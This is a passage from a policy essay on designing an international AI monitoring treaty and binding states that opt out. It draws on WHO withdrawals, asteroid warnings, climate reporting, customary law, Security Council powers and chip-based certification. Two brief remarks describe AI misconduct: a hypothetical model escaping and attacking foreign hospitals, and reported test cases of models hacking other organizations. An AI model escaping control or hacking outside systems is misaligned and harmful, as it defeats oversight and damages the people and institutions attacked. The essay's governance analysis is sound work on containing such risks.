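The United States completely rejected the amendments in July 2025. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a release from the US health department (HHS), says they would otherwise have bound the country even though it was already leaving WHO. The department also said the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns. *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) quotes experts who called this "entirely untrue". The text of the amendments supports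 the experts, since WHO's recommendations remain non-binding. But the episode suggests that limiting an AI authority to monitoring would not stop politicians from describing it as a world government.

Ten other states rejected the amendments. Seven of the eleven, including Germany and Canada, did so because their parliaments had not yet approved the changes, and they intended to accept them later. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political reasons. Different versions of the rules therefore apply to different states, at least for a time. WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", its highest level of alert, but the states that rejected the amendments have not accepted that such a level exists.

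An AI treaty could use the same procedure, since a government that had to reject a new reporting duty in public might find it easier to stay silent and accept it. But the treaty should avoid a loophole in the health regulations, which let other states challenge a partial exclusion but not a complete rejection. A government that wants to escape scrutiny therefore does better to reject everything.

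### Leaving the World Health Organization

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving WHO altogether. HHS states that the exit took effect on 22 January 2026. By then the government had ended its funding, recalled its staff and left WHO's committees and technical working groups.

WHO does not accept that the United States has completed its withdrawal. WHO's constitution has no general withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved a right to leave on one year's notice, provided it met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. It has not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026) concludes that payment is a condition of leaving and that the United States is therefore still legally a member, though an inactive one. The size of the debt is unclear; Just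 Security put it at $133 million or more, while CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* gave $278 million.

Argentina gave notice two months after the United States but had not reserved a right to leave. It relied on the general law of treaties, which sometimes allows withdrawal from a treaty with no exit clause. Think Global Health (2026) reported that WHO's director-general rejected this argument. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly took note of Argentina's letter and decided that no further action was desirable. According to *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026), this avoided a precedent for leaving but left Argentina's legal status unresolved. The same assembly moved to suspend American voting rights by 2027 over the unpaid dues.

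The ambiguity has some advantages. Seven Soviet-bloc states announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, and WHO listed them as inactive. When they wanted to return a few years later, they paid part of what they owed and did not have to join again. But an AI authority would need to know whether a state with frontier models still had to report them, so its treaty should say exactly how a state leaves.

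A country can leave WHO without leaving the health regulations. The Holy See is a party to them but not a member of WHO. Argentina wants a similar arrangement, and its ambassador said that it would keep following the regulations and remain in the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's semi-independent regional body, according to Fletcher (2026), in *Argentina*. The United States has also stayed in the regional body so far, but KFF reports that its government maintains the regulations no longer bind it. If WHO is right that the United States is still a member, the country is still bound by the version of the regulations that applied before the 2024 amendments.

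Think Global Health suggested that the assembly could have accepted Argentina's exit on conditions, such as a binding promise to keep reporting outbreaks. It called this the most responsible option but noted that WHO has no way to enforce such a promise. The AI authority would have the same difficulty with a state that left, which is a good reason to make the opt-out generous enough that states prefer it to leaving.

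### What still reaches other countries

An outbreak soon tested the effect of these exits. On 2 May 2026 Britain notified WHO of severe respiratory illness aboard the *Hondius*, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship that had sailed from Argentina. The cause was Andes virus, which rodents carry in South America and which occasionally spreads between people. WHO (2026) counted 13 cases and three deaths by July, and health officials followed up contacts in 33 countries and territories.

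Think Global Health found it unclear whether Argentina should have reported the outbreak to WHO or to the regional body. This mattered little because Britain had reported it. Argentina and Chile supplied laboratory materials, which WHO distributed to other countries. The American government said the health regulations no longer applied to it, but WHO officials still exchanged information with the United States under those regulations, according to an NBC report cited by The Jerusalem Post.

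This is encouraging, but the *Hondius* was an easy test. The virus was already known, it did not spread easily, and the passengers' home countries had patients of their own to report. If nine people fell ill in a Ruritanian city and none had travelled, no other government would have a case to report.

Cooperation with the United States has also weakened. Good Authority reports that former US health officials criticized their government for communicating slowly during the outbreak, and that one expert called the national disease-control agency "not even a player" in the global response. To help fill the gap, New York State and New York City have joined WHO's outbreak response network, whose members meet weekly and exchange reports, according to Health Policy Watch.

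The federal government has explored agreements with individual countries that would give it outbreak data directly. Lawrence Gostin, an expert on global health law, told Fortune (2026) that the government was unlikely to reach more than a couple of dozen agreements. He doubted that China, where doctors first notice many new viruses, would sign one. Even two dozen good agreements would leave most of the world uncovered. Outbreaks are most likely to go unnoticed in countries with weak laboratories, and these countries have little to offer in a bilateral deal.

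The US exit from WHO also hurts the remaining members. The United States had been WHO's largest donor, and WHO cut almost 3,000 posts, 22% of its staff, in the first half of 2025. An AI authority that relied on one or two rich members for funding would be just as vulnerable to their leaving, and those members would probably be the states it most needed to monitor.

### Scanning for outbreaks with AI

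WHO can learn of an outbreak without hearing from the government concerned. Its system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, collects news articles, official notices and other public material from around the world. Software, some of it AI, translates and sorts the material and picks out possible outbreaks, and human analysts decide which ones to pursue. WHO is thus an international body that already uses AI to monitor a global risk.

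On 31 December 2019, the system picked up a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, so WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak without a notification from China. The next day, WHO asked China to verify the report. It received information on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit in Article 10 had passed.

Scanning the news can reveal that people are ill, but identifying the cause usually takes samples from patients and a laboratory. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna used that genome, which news reports could not have supplied, to settle the design of its vaccine within two days.

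Scanning is also least effective in countries that censor news of outbreaks, where it would be most useful. If Ruritania forbids its newspapers to mention the hospital, the software may find only a few posts that censors have missed. Other countries could test arriving passengers or waste water from aircraft, but this would detect the virus only after it had left Ruritania. A state can therefore opt out of disease monitoring, but outbreaks would be detected later, which would harm its own patients as well as people abroad.

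The AI treaty could require every member only to report unusual outbreaks, answer questions about them and share genomes. Hospitals, vaccination and lockdowns could remain domestic matters. The health regulations already contain most of the mandatory duties, so the authority would do better to help WHO analyse the reports than to collect a second set.

### Finding asteroids

Asteroid monitoring needs much less cooperation. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. Automated systems soon calculated a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* estimated its width at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to severely damage the region it struck.

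Two international groups deal with asteroids that might hit Earth. Both grew out of UN recommendations in 2013, and neither can give orders to a state. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories with the centres that calculate orbits, and it issues a formal notice when the chance of an impact reaches 1%. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, whose members are mainly space agencies, considers how to respond.

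IAWN sent its notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), to the planning group and the UN's office for space affairs on 29 January 2025, when the estimated chance of impact was 1.3%. The estimate peaked at 3.1% in February and had dropped to 0.004%, or about 1 in 26,000, by 24 February, according to IAWN (2025). In the meantime, IAWN had decided to send another notice if the chance rose above 10%, according to its *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025).

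In most false alarms, astronomers expect the estimated chance of impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Suppose they know only that the asteroid will cross a line 400,000 kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of a hit is about 3%. Better observations then halve the line's length. If Earth still lies on it, the chance doubles to about 6%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the chance falls to almost nothing. Detlef Koschny, the planning group's chair, gave Scientific American a similar explanation while the estimate was still rising. An authority that published such figures would have to explain this every time, or people would conclude that the danger was growing.

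Ruritania cannot meaningfully opt out of this monitoring, because a telescope in another country can track the asteroid just as well. Nor could it easily hide or exaggerate the danger, because three centres, one at NASA and two in Europe, calculated the risk from a worldwide network's pooled observations and compared their results.

But a state can withhold its instruments. The search for asteroids needs telescopes in both hemispheres, and NASA pays for a large share of it, so an American withdrawal would leave more asteroids undiscovered until others built replacements. Armed forces also hold useful data. American military satellites record the flashes of small asteroids that explode in the atmosphere, and the United States publishes many of these records. In June 2002 an asteroid exploded over the Mediterranean with roughly the energy of a nuclear bomb, while India and Pakistan were close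 to war. If it had exploded over their border, either government might have mistaken it for an attack, and quick access to the satellite data could have helped show that it was not one.

Telescopes miss some asteroids, including the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013. It came from the direction of the Sun, and nobody detected it before the flash. The explosion injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. Better cooperation between states would not have helped, but a space telescope designed to look closer to the Sun might have.

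### Deflecting asteroids

NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) called the episode an invaluable opportunity to test notification procedures. The episode did not test what governments would do if the estimated chance of impact kept rising, and they are likely to disagree about how to respond.

Deflection is technically plausible. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. To protect Earth, a spacecraft would need to change an asteroid's speed only very slightly if it did so years in advance. As a rule of thumb, a change in speed of Δv made a time t before impact moves the asteroid along its path by about 3 × Δv × t. A change of one centimetre per second, ten years ahead, moves it by about 9,500 kilometres. That is more than Earth's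 radius of 6,400 kilometres, so even an asteroid heading for the centre of the planet should miss.

But if the spacecraft achieves only half of that change, the asteroid moves by about 4,700 kilometres and still hits Earth, but in a different place. The possible impact points for 2024 YR4 lay in a band across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and southern Asia. A failed deflection could have moved the impact from Nigeria to India, or from the open ocean to a city, and the government that launched the spacecraft would, in effect, have chosen who was hit.

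No treaty settles who may make that choice. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group can recommend a mission but cannot authorize one. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes a state pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, but it is doubtful whether an asteroid pushed by a spacecraft counts as a space object. A nuclear explosion might be the only option for a large asteroid discovered late, but the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space. The UN Security Council could probably approve a mission anyway, unless one of its five permanent members vetoed it.

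No existing treaty clearly obliges a state with suitable rockets to deflect an asteroid on behalf of a state without any. A state usually opts out of a matter to keep outsiders from interfering, but Ruritania would lose a great deal by opting out of decisions about deflection. The treaty should give every country in the danger zone a hearing, including those that have opted out of everything else. Asteroid warnings hardly need a mandatory clause beyond a duty to publish relevant data quickly.

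### The American withdrawals from the climate treaties

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered a withdrawal from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect no sooner than a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States remains a party until at least January 2027.

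Leaving the UN climate convention could have more lasting consequences than leaving the Paris Agreement. Joe Biden took the United States back into the agreement in 2021 without asking the Senate, but only parties to the convention may join the agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

The Paris Agreement separates domestic choices from international reporting, much as the arrangement for Ruritania does. Each state chooses its own emissions target and how to pursue it, but must report its emissions and progress for review by foreign experts. The agreement's compliance committee can open a case on its own initiative if a state fails to submit a target or a required report, but not if the state misses its target. The United States withdrew despite these limits and a provision that the reporting system respect national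 sovereignty.

Before either exit took effect, the United States missed the April 2025 deadline for the annual inventory of greenhouse gas emissions that the convention requires of developed countries. The Environmental Protection Agency had compiled the figures, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained them through a freedom of information request and published them. Outsiders could not do this in a country without freedom of information laws, so the same refusal to report would hide more there.

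### Measuring emissions from space

Satellites can replace part of what a government stops reporting. They are most useful for methane, the main component of natural gas, which traps far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Since 2022, the UN Environment Programme has run the Methane Alert and Response System, which uses satellite data. Some satellites survey the whole planet daily and show roughly where methane is unusually concentrated. Others take more detailed images, which analysts can use with machine learning to trace a plume to a particular well or pipeline. The programme then alerts the government or the company and later publishes the data.

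Satellites can detect methane leaks without the consent of the state concerned, and they have found enormous ones in Turkmenistan, one of the most closed countries in the world. Repairs still require consent. By late 2025 the UN's methane alert system had sent more than 3,500 alerts, and governments and companies were answering about 12% of them, up from 1% a year earlier. One alert led to the repair of a leak in Algeria that had continued since 1999.

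Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to measure than methane emissions because the air already contains about 425 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 2 parts per million of methane. Even a large power station adds little to that background. Satellites can detect some of the biggest sources on a clear day, but their data are not enough to compile a national inventory. It is also hard to distinguish emissions from a city's cars and its boilers by satellite. Outsiders can estimate a country's total from the fuel it produces and trades, though they depend partly on the country's own statistics. Estimates of farming emissions are even less certain.

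Ground instruments in neighbouring countries can also help. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, had risen although no country had declared any new production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply. That success depended on tracking a single gas with few legitimate sources, and on a government willing to act.

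All of this monitoring depends on whoever owns the instruments. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending two NASA missions that measure carbon dioxide from orbit. A large state can therefore weaken climate monitoring even though it cannot hide from it, much as the United States could weaken the search for asteroids.

### Why energy policy is domestic and emissions are not

Ruritania might run its data centre on coal, nuclear power or wind. Its own people pay the electricity bills, work in the mines and live next to the reactors, so the choice is largely theirs. Carbon dioxide, however, mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or two. A tonne from Ruritania warms other countries as much as a tonne of their own, whether it came from a power station or a cement works.

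Other states therefore have an interest in Ruritania's total emissions, but not in the policy behind them. Ruritania could report the total and keep its energy policy to itself. The two can be kept separate unless someone orders Ruritania to cut its emissions, which would force it to burn less coal or close factories. Other law may still constrain Ruritania's choice, since the International Court of Justice advised in 2025 that states also have a duty under general international law to prevent significant harm to the climate.

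The capability test, which works fairly well for AI models, does not suit climate change, because the harm comes from the combined emissions of millions of sources and no single power station could cause a catastrophe. A small country's refusal to report therefore does little damage, but a refusal by the United States, which emits about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, leaves a large gap in the data.

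Of the three domains, climate has the weakest case for mandatory monitoring. Satellites and fuel statistics already provide part of the information, countries are asked to report the rest under the existing climate convention, and the main obstacle to slowing climate change is a lack of action rather than a lack of information. A mandatory climate clause would also give the United States another reason to reject a treaty whose main purpose is to monitor frontier AI. The authority could publish satellite measurements of every country, including those that opted out, and leave national reports to the climate convention.

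The table compares what an opt-out from monitoring would mean for each danger.

| Danger | What only the state can supply | What others can do without it | Present duty | Opt-out from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Data from its own telescopes and military sensors | Find and track the asteroid from elsewhere | Voluntary sharing of warnings, with no clear duty to deflect | Impossible |
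| Pandemics | Early case reports, samples and genomes | Scan public sources and test travellers | Detect and report outbreaks, while WHO's advice on the response is not binding | Possible but harmful |
| Climate | Reliable detail on small and scattered sources | Measure large methane leaks and estimate carbon dioxide from fuel use | Report emissions and pursue a target that the state sets itself | Partly replaceable |

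## Whether a state can be bound without its consent

Ruritania owes its reports because it joined the treaty, whatever it has since opted out of. If it had never joined, or had left after a change of government, the members would be just as worried about the data centre, but they would need another ground for demanding information about it.

The starting rule favours Ruritania, because a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. This rule is Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the matching rule for treaties that involve international organizations, calls this a fundamental principle and reports that the drafters argued mainly about the rule's consequences and exceptions.

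An outsider can still accept a treaty duty. Under Article 35 it must do so expressly and in writing, and under Article 37 it then needs the parties' consent to drop the duty, unless they agreed otherwise. A non-party that accepted the reporting duty by letter could therefore find it harder to get out of the duty than a member with a right to leave on a year's notice, so a careful government would write an end date into the letter. Benefits are easier to extend, because Article 36 presumes that an outsider assents to a right the parties offer it, though the outsider must meet any conditions attached. Under Article 38, a treaty rule may also come to bind outsiders as customary law, which develops from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it.

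The members could try four ways around the consent rule: customary law, an order from the UN Security Council, consent that Ruritania gave earlier, and benefits that depend on accepting the monitoring.

### The duty to prevent harm

Customary law already contains a duty to prevent harm to other states, and the International Court of Justice traced the duty's history in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal, ruling on a Canadian smelter whose fumes had damaged land in Washington State, held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The Court stated the duty more broadly in 1949 in the *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The Court could not establish who laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known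 about them and should have warned the ships.

The duty is one of due diligence. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it, but it does not break the law merely because harm occurs. A state must take more care when the harm is more likely or more serious, and a rich state must take more care than a poor one.

Much of the detail comes from the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had authorized two pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina. The Court held that Uruguay broke its procedural duties by failing to co-operate with Argentina and their joint river commission while planning the mills, but did not break its environmental duties by letting one of them open. According to McIntyre, in *The World Court’s Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, the judgment linked notification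 of new projects to due diligence and made an environmental impact assessment an essential requirement of customary law for activities that might cause harm across a border. But the Court let each state decide what the assessment should contain. Argentina received a declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongly, and the mill kept running.

The 2025 opinion extended the duty in two ways that matter for AI. The Court held that the duty covers global dangers to which many states contribute, and not only, as some states had argued, direct harm from one country to another, such as smoke drifting over a border. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) notes that the Court also rejected some large emitters' argument that the climate treaties take precedence over other law. Customary duties are the same for every state, whether or not it has joined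 the treaties.

The Court then said that a state outside the climate treaties may in certain instances satisfy customary law by co-operating with the parties as a member would. If it does not co-operate in this way, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply. The United States has left the Paris Agreement and could soon be outside the climate convention too. The opinion was unanimous but is not legally binding, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*.

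A similar burden would help an AI authority a lot, since Ruritania would have to show that its own supervision was as good as the members' system. But the Court was able to take its standard from climate treaties that almost every state had joined and applied for years. An AI treaty with 30 members would be a much weaker basis for a standard, so customary law is likely to help the authority most after most states have joined the treaty and applied it.

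### Whether the duty already covers AI

A state's duty to prevent harm to other states arguably covers AI. *Corfu Channel* concerned mines rather than pollution, so the duty is not limited to the environment. A model that escaped from Ruritania and shut down foreign hospitals would injure other states at least as badly as smelter fumes do. If the possible harm is catastrophic, even a modest probability calls for a lot of care, which includes assessing the danger and warning those exposed to it. On this argument, Ruritania would already have a duty to test its frontier models and to tell its neighbours about alarming results.

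Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not excuse failing to prevent irreversible harm, is a general principle of international law. Combined with the human right to life, they say, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. The Court was more cautious in its 2025 opinion, treating precaution as a guide to how much care states must take under their duty to prevent environmental harm. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, Ruritania could comply by setting up a strict national inspectorate that reports to nobody abroad.

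The argument's weak points are foreseeability, proof and access. On foreseeability, the Court could describe the climate risk as "indisputably established" because decades of scientific reports supported it. There is no comparable evidence for AI catastrophe, and informed forecasters' estimates of the risk have differed by a factor of more than a hundred. But a lower standard may be enough, because the Court endorsed an earlier ruling that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The Court added that states must actively look for the information they need.

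Such indications are now hard to miss. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models hacked other organizations during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *AI accountability*. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that tech leaders' own warnings make legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. A government whose leading companies issue such warnings could hardly claim to be surprised if one of their models broke into a foreign network. But it could still argue that nobody had shown how a break-in would lead to a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. Foreseeability is therefore easiest to establish for the smaller harms.

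Proof is a bigger difficulty. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court found "no conclusive evidence in the record" that Uruguay had been careless (Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). Argentina could at least take samples from the river, whereas Ruritania's neighbours cannot test a model that has never left the data centre. They could get some help from *Corfu Channel*, in which the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory where the direct evidence was. A commentary from Columbia Law School stresses that the standard is objective and does not depend largely on the state's discretion, so Ruritania could not simply declare its own precautions adequate.

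All this depends on a court being able to hear the case, which normally requires both states' consent. The United States withdrew its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China does not accept it either.

*Corfu Channel* is least helpful on access. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the Albanian part of the channel without permission, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The Court held unanimously that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had a duty to warn of the mines. The 2025 opinion comes slightly closer to supporting monitoring. In it, the Court said that states must notify and consult others in some circumstances, and warned them not to treat their climate efforts as "an entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny". But the scrutiny it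 meant works mostly through national reports, and the passage concerns a duty to co-operate in protecting the environment. A court would have to go well beyond the passage to derive a right to inspect data centres.

Customary law applies to every state, and no single government can veto it. But a state that objects openly and consistently while a new rule is forming can usually exempt itself. The American rejection of global AI governance looks like the beginning of such an objection. Customary law also develops slowly, and the ruling that states must assess the impact of risky projects came sixty-nine years after the smelter award.

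### An order from the Security Council

Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-member states follow the Charter's principles, as far as necessary for peace and security. Hardly any states are now outside the UN, so this apparent power to bind non-members applies to very few. Ruritania is presumably a member, and under Article 25 members have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council's power over Ruritania therefore also rests on consent, which Ruritania gave in very general terms when it joined.

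Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order measures that every UN member must carry out, once the Council has determined that a situation threatens or breaches the peace. The Council interprets "threat to the peace" broadly. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, so a dangerous AI model could presumably qualify.

Most of the Council's orders deal with a particular crisis, but Resolution 1540 works more like a law for every state. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. It requires all states to prohibit terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials and technology for making them. India, Israel and Pakistan have to comply although they never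 joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The controls extend to technology on national control lists that could help design such a weapon, so they arguably cover some biological design tools.

A Security Council resolution like Resolution 1540 could require every state to license large training runs, but it is less certain that one could impose monitoring. Resolution 1540 requires states to pass and enforce laws but only "calls upon" them to report what they have done, and the committee that reads the reports has no inspectors. The Council has imposed intrusive inspections on individual states, but the most famous case, Iraq in 1991, came just after Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

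The Council can act fast. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism. But a decision of this kind needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. China and the United States, which have nearly all the frontier computing power, therefore each have a veto, and neither has to abstain when an order concerns its own companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the referral of violations to the Council as "highly politicized" and argues for faster responses than referral usually produces.

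The same proposal points out that the permanent members share some interests, including preventing global catastrophes and keeping small groups from using AI to threaten them. The Council would be most useful if the United States and China had already agreed on a reporting duty and wanted to extend it to every other state. It could then bind Ruritania within weeks, unless a permanent member used its veto to protect Ruritania. Governments without a veto would resent this, as several did in 2004 when they complained that the nuclear powers were making law for everybody else.

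### Consent given in advance

If Ruritania joins and later leaves, the treaty's terms on withdrawal apply, and the Vienna Convention supplies rules where the treaty is silent. A state generally cannot withdraw from only part of a treaty, so Ruritania could not renounce the monitoring and keep the benefits of membership. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. Under Article 70, Ruritania's treaty duties would normally end when it leaves, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Under Article 43, it would keep any duty it has under other international law, including the duty to prevent harm.

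Some treaties continue to bind states after they leave. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a state's withdrawal. Italy left at the beginning of 2016, but the British oil company Rockhopper brought a claim against it in 2017 and won about €190 million in 2022. A review committee later annulled the award for unrelated reasons. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, but the Court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed there while the country was a member. In March 2025, Philippine police arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the Court's warrant. Duterte had by then fallen out with the government, and an arrest would have been very unlikely under a friendlier one.

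The standard nuclear inspection agreement has no such clause. It lasts only as long as the state remains in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so North Korea could argue that its duty to admit inspectors ended when it left. To close this gap, the Security Council in 2009 encouraged exporters to include a contract term requiring that inspections of the equipment and material they supplied continue even if the buyer ended its inspection agreement.

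The AI treaty could copy both methods. Its reporting duties could continue for ten years after a state leaves, and members could sell advanced chips under contracts that require monitoring for as long as the chips are in use. The contracts might be more effective than the treaty clause, since a state that broke one would find it hard to buy replacement chips.

Advance consent binds only states that gave it by joining or buying something, but it applies as soon as they leave, because nobody has to negotiate or vote. A great power cannot lawfully cancel its promise, but it can ignore it or refuse to make it. A long period of duties after exit might also deter governments from joining. The promise covers only the version of the treaty that the state accepted, so an old list of reportable systems might omit those that have since become dangerous.

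### Certified countries

Trager and colleagues propose a way to put pressure on states that have made no commitments. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify the countries that applied them, rather than individual companies. National regulators would carry out the inspections, which would keep most company secrets within the country, though a country without enough experts could ask the organization to inspect for it. The standards might require licences for training runs above a set amount of computing and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

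Participating states would enforce the scheme through trade. They would refuse imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. To be certified, a country might have to write these restrictions into its own law. This is a clever requirement because punishing a state normally also hurts the states that do it, so each hopes another will act. Restrictions already in law would apply automatically, and a government would have to make a political effort to lift them.

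The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, works in a broadly similar way. It has no treaty, but it publishes 40 recommendations, evaluates whether countries follow them and lists those with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat business with a listed country more cautiously. The United Arab Emirates was put on the "grey list" in March 2022 and removed in February 2024 after tightening its controls. According to Trager and colleagues, the share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but they concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. An AI certificate might have the same weakness, since a country could have every required law in place and a dangerous training run could still go ahead there.

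The task force has also worked better against middling states than against powerful ones. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but turned down several requests from Ukraine to blacklist Russia. Certification would probably follow this pattern. Ruritania needs new chips every few years and customers abroad, so it would have a strong reason to comply. If the United States refused certification, other countries would have to ban products made with most of the world's best models and risk losing their own supply of American chips. Trager and colleagues themselves warn that the stricter version of the scheme could unravel if a few key markets left.

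The import ban also looks harder to apply than it did in 2023. AI now writes a large share of new software, so customs officers would have to find out whether an uncertified model had helped write the software in goods such as washing machines. The chip restrictions are more practical because chips are physical objects made in a few factories.

Certification needs no Security Council vote, and a small group of states could start it, perhaps quickly. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated the 1944 convention on civil aviation in about a month. Getting most of the world to comply would probably take much longer, judging by the ten-year record on money laundering.

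### Benefits for states "in good standing"

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a more drastic bargain in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. A coalition of democracies would build it together and ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

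Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they agreed to stop training frontier models. In return they would get:

- cheap but restricted access to the project's models
- the right to trade in AI-related products
- a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty
- part of a 10% stake in the project, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population

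Other countries would get none of this and would lose access to AI-related trade. MacAskill presents the plan as a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

Ruritania would have to give up its frontier model altogether, which is a much heavier burden than monitoring. An AI authority could keep the same structure but ask for less, by letting a non-party buy chips and use members' models if it reported its training runs. This fits Article 36 of the Vienna Convention, which allows a treaty to give non-parties rights with conditions attached. If Ruritania stopped reporting, it would lose the benefits but would not have broken any law. The authority should share its warnings about escaped models whether or not Ruritania reports, however, because an attack that Ruritania failed to stop could spread to the members.

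MacAskill sees a coalition as having an advantage over a UN-led project because it is less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. The coalition avoids an American veto largely by giving the United States control. A great power that stayed outside, such as China, might be able to build its own chips and models and do without the coalition's benefits. The plan could begin as soon as the United States wanted it, and MacAskill thinks this is much more likely if American leaders come to expect a sudden leap in AI abilities.

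### When pressure stops being consent

If Ruritania signed only because it could not get chips otherwise, its signature would still be valid. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, and the article does not mention trade. During the negotiations, many developing countries wanted the article to cover economic pressure too. They settled for the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties' *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which condemns such pressure but does not make the resulting treaties void.

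The International Court of Justice has also tolerated considerable economic pressure. In the 1980s the United States cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and then stopped nearly all trade with it. The Court ruled in 1986 that these measures did not violate the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries.

An agreement can be legally valid and still unfair. One way to tell an offer from a threat is to ask what Ruritania had a right to beforehand. Nobody owes it advanced chips, so a refusal to sell them leaves it no worse off than it was entitled to be. Blocking its food imports or calling in an unrelated loan would be a threat. By this standard, one of MacAskill's benefits, a promise not to violate a state's sovereignty, is badly chosen. Every state already has a right to its sovereignty, so the promise cannot be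 a reward for good behaviour. If withholding it amounted to a threat of force, Article 52 could make the agreement void.

World trade law offers a more detailed test. Trager and colleagues expect that states may have to justify restrictions before the World Trade Organization as necessary for safety. A panel would consider:

- how important the protected interest is
- how much the restriction contributes to protecting it
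- how severely it limits trade
- whether a milder alternative is reasonably available

Refusing to supply chips for very large data centres until their owners report would probably pass the test, because the restriction targets the source of the danger and ends when the reports arrive. A ban on every Ruritanian product made with AI would be much harder to justify. The test would only weakly restrain powerful states, because the organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 and a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

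The number of suppliers also matters. A buyer with several can reject unreasonable terms, but one American company sells most of the world's AI chips, and a government that cannot get them may have to accept whatever the US government asks. The conditions would be easier to defend if the supplying countries reported their own training runs on the same terms, and Ruritania would have less reason to cheat. That matters because a monitor depends heavily on honest reports, and a government that signed under pressure may disclose as little as it can.

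## How an opted-out state would be monitored

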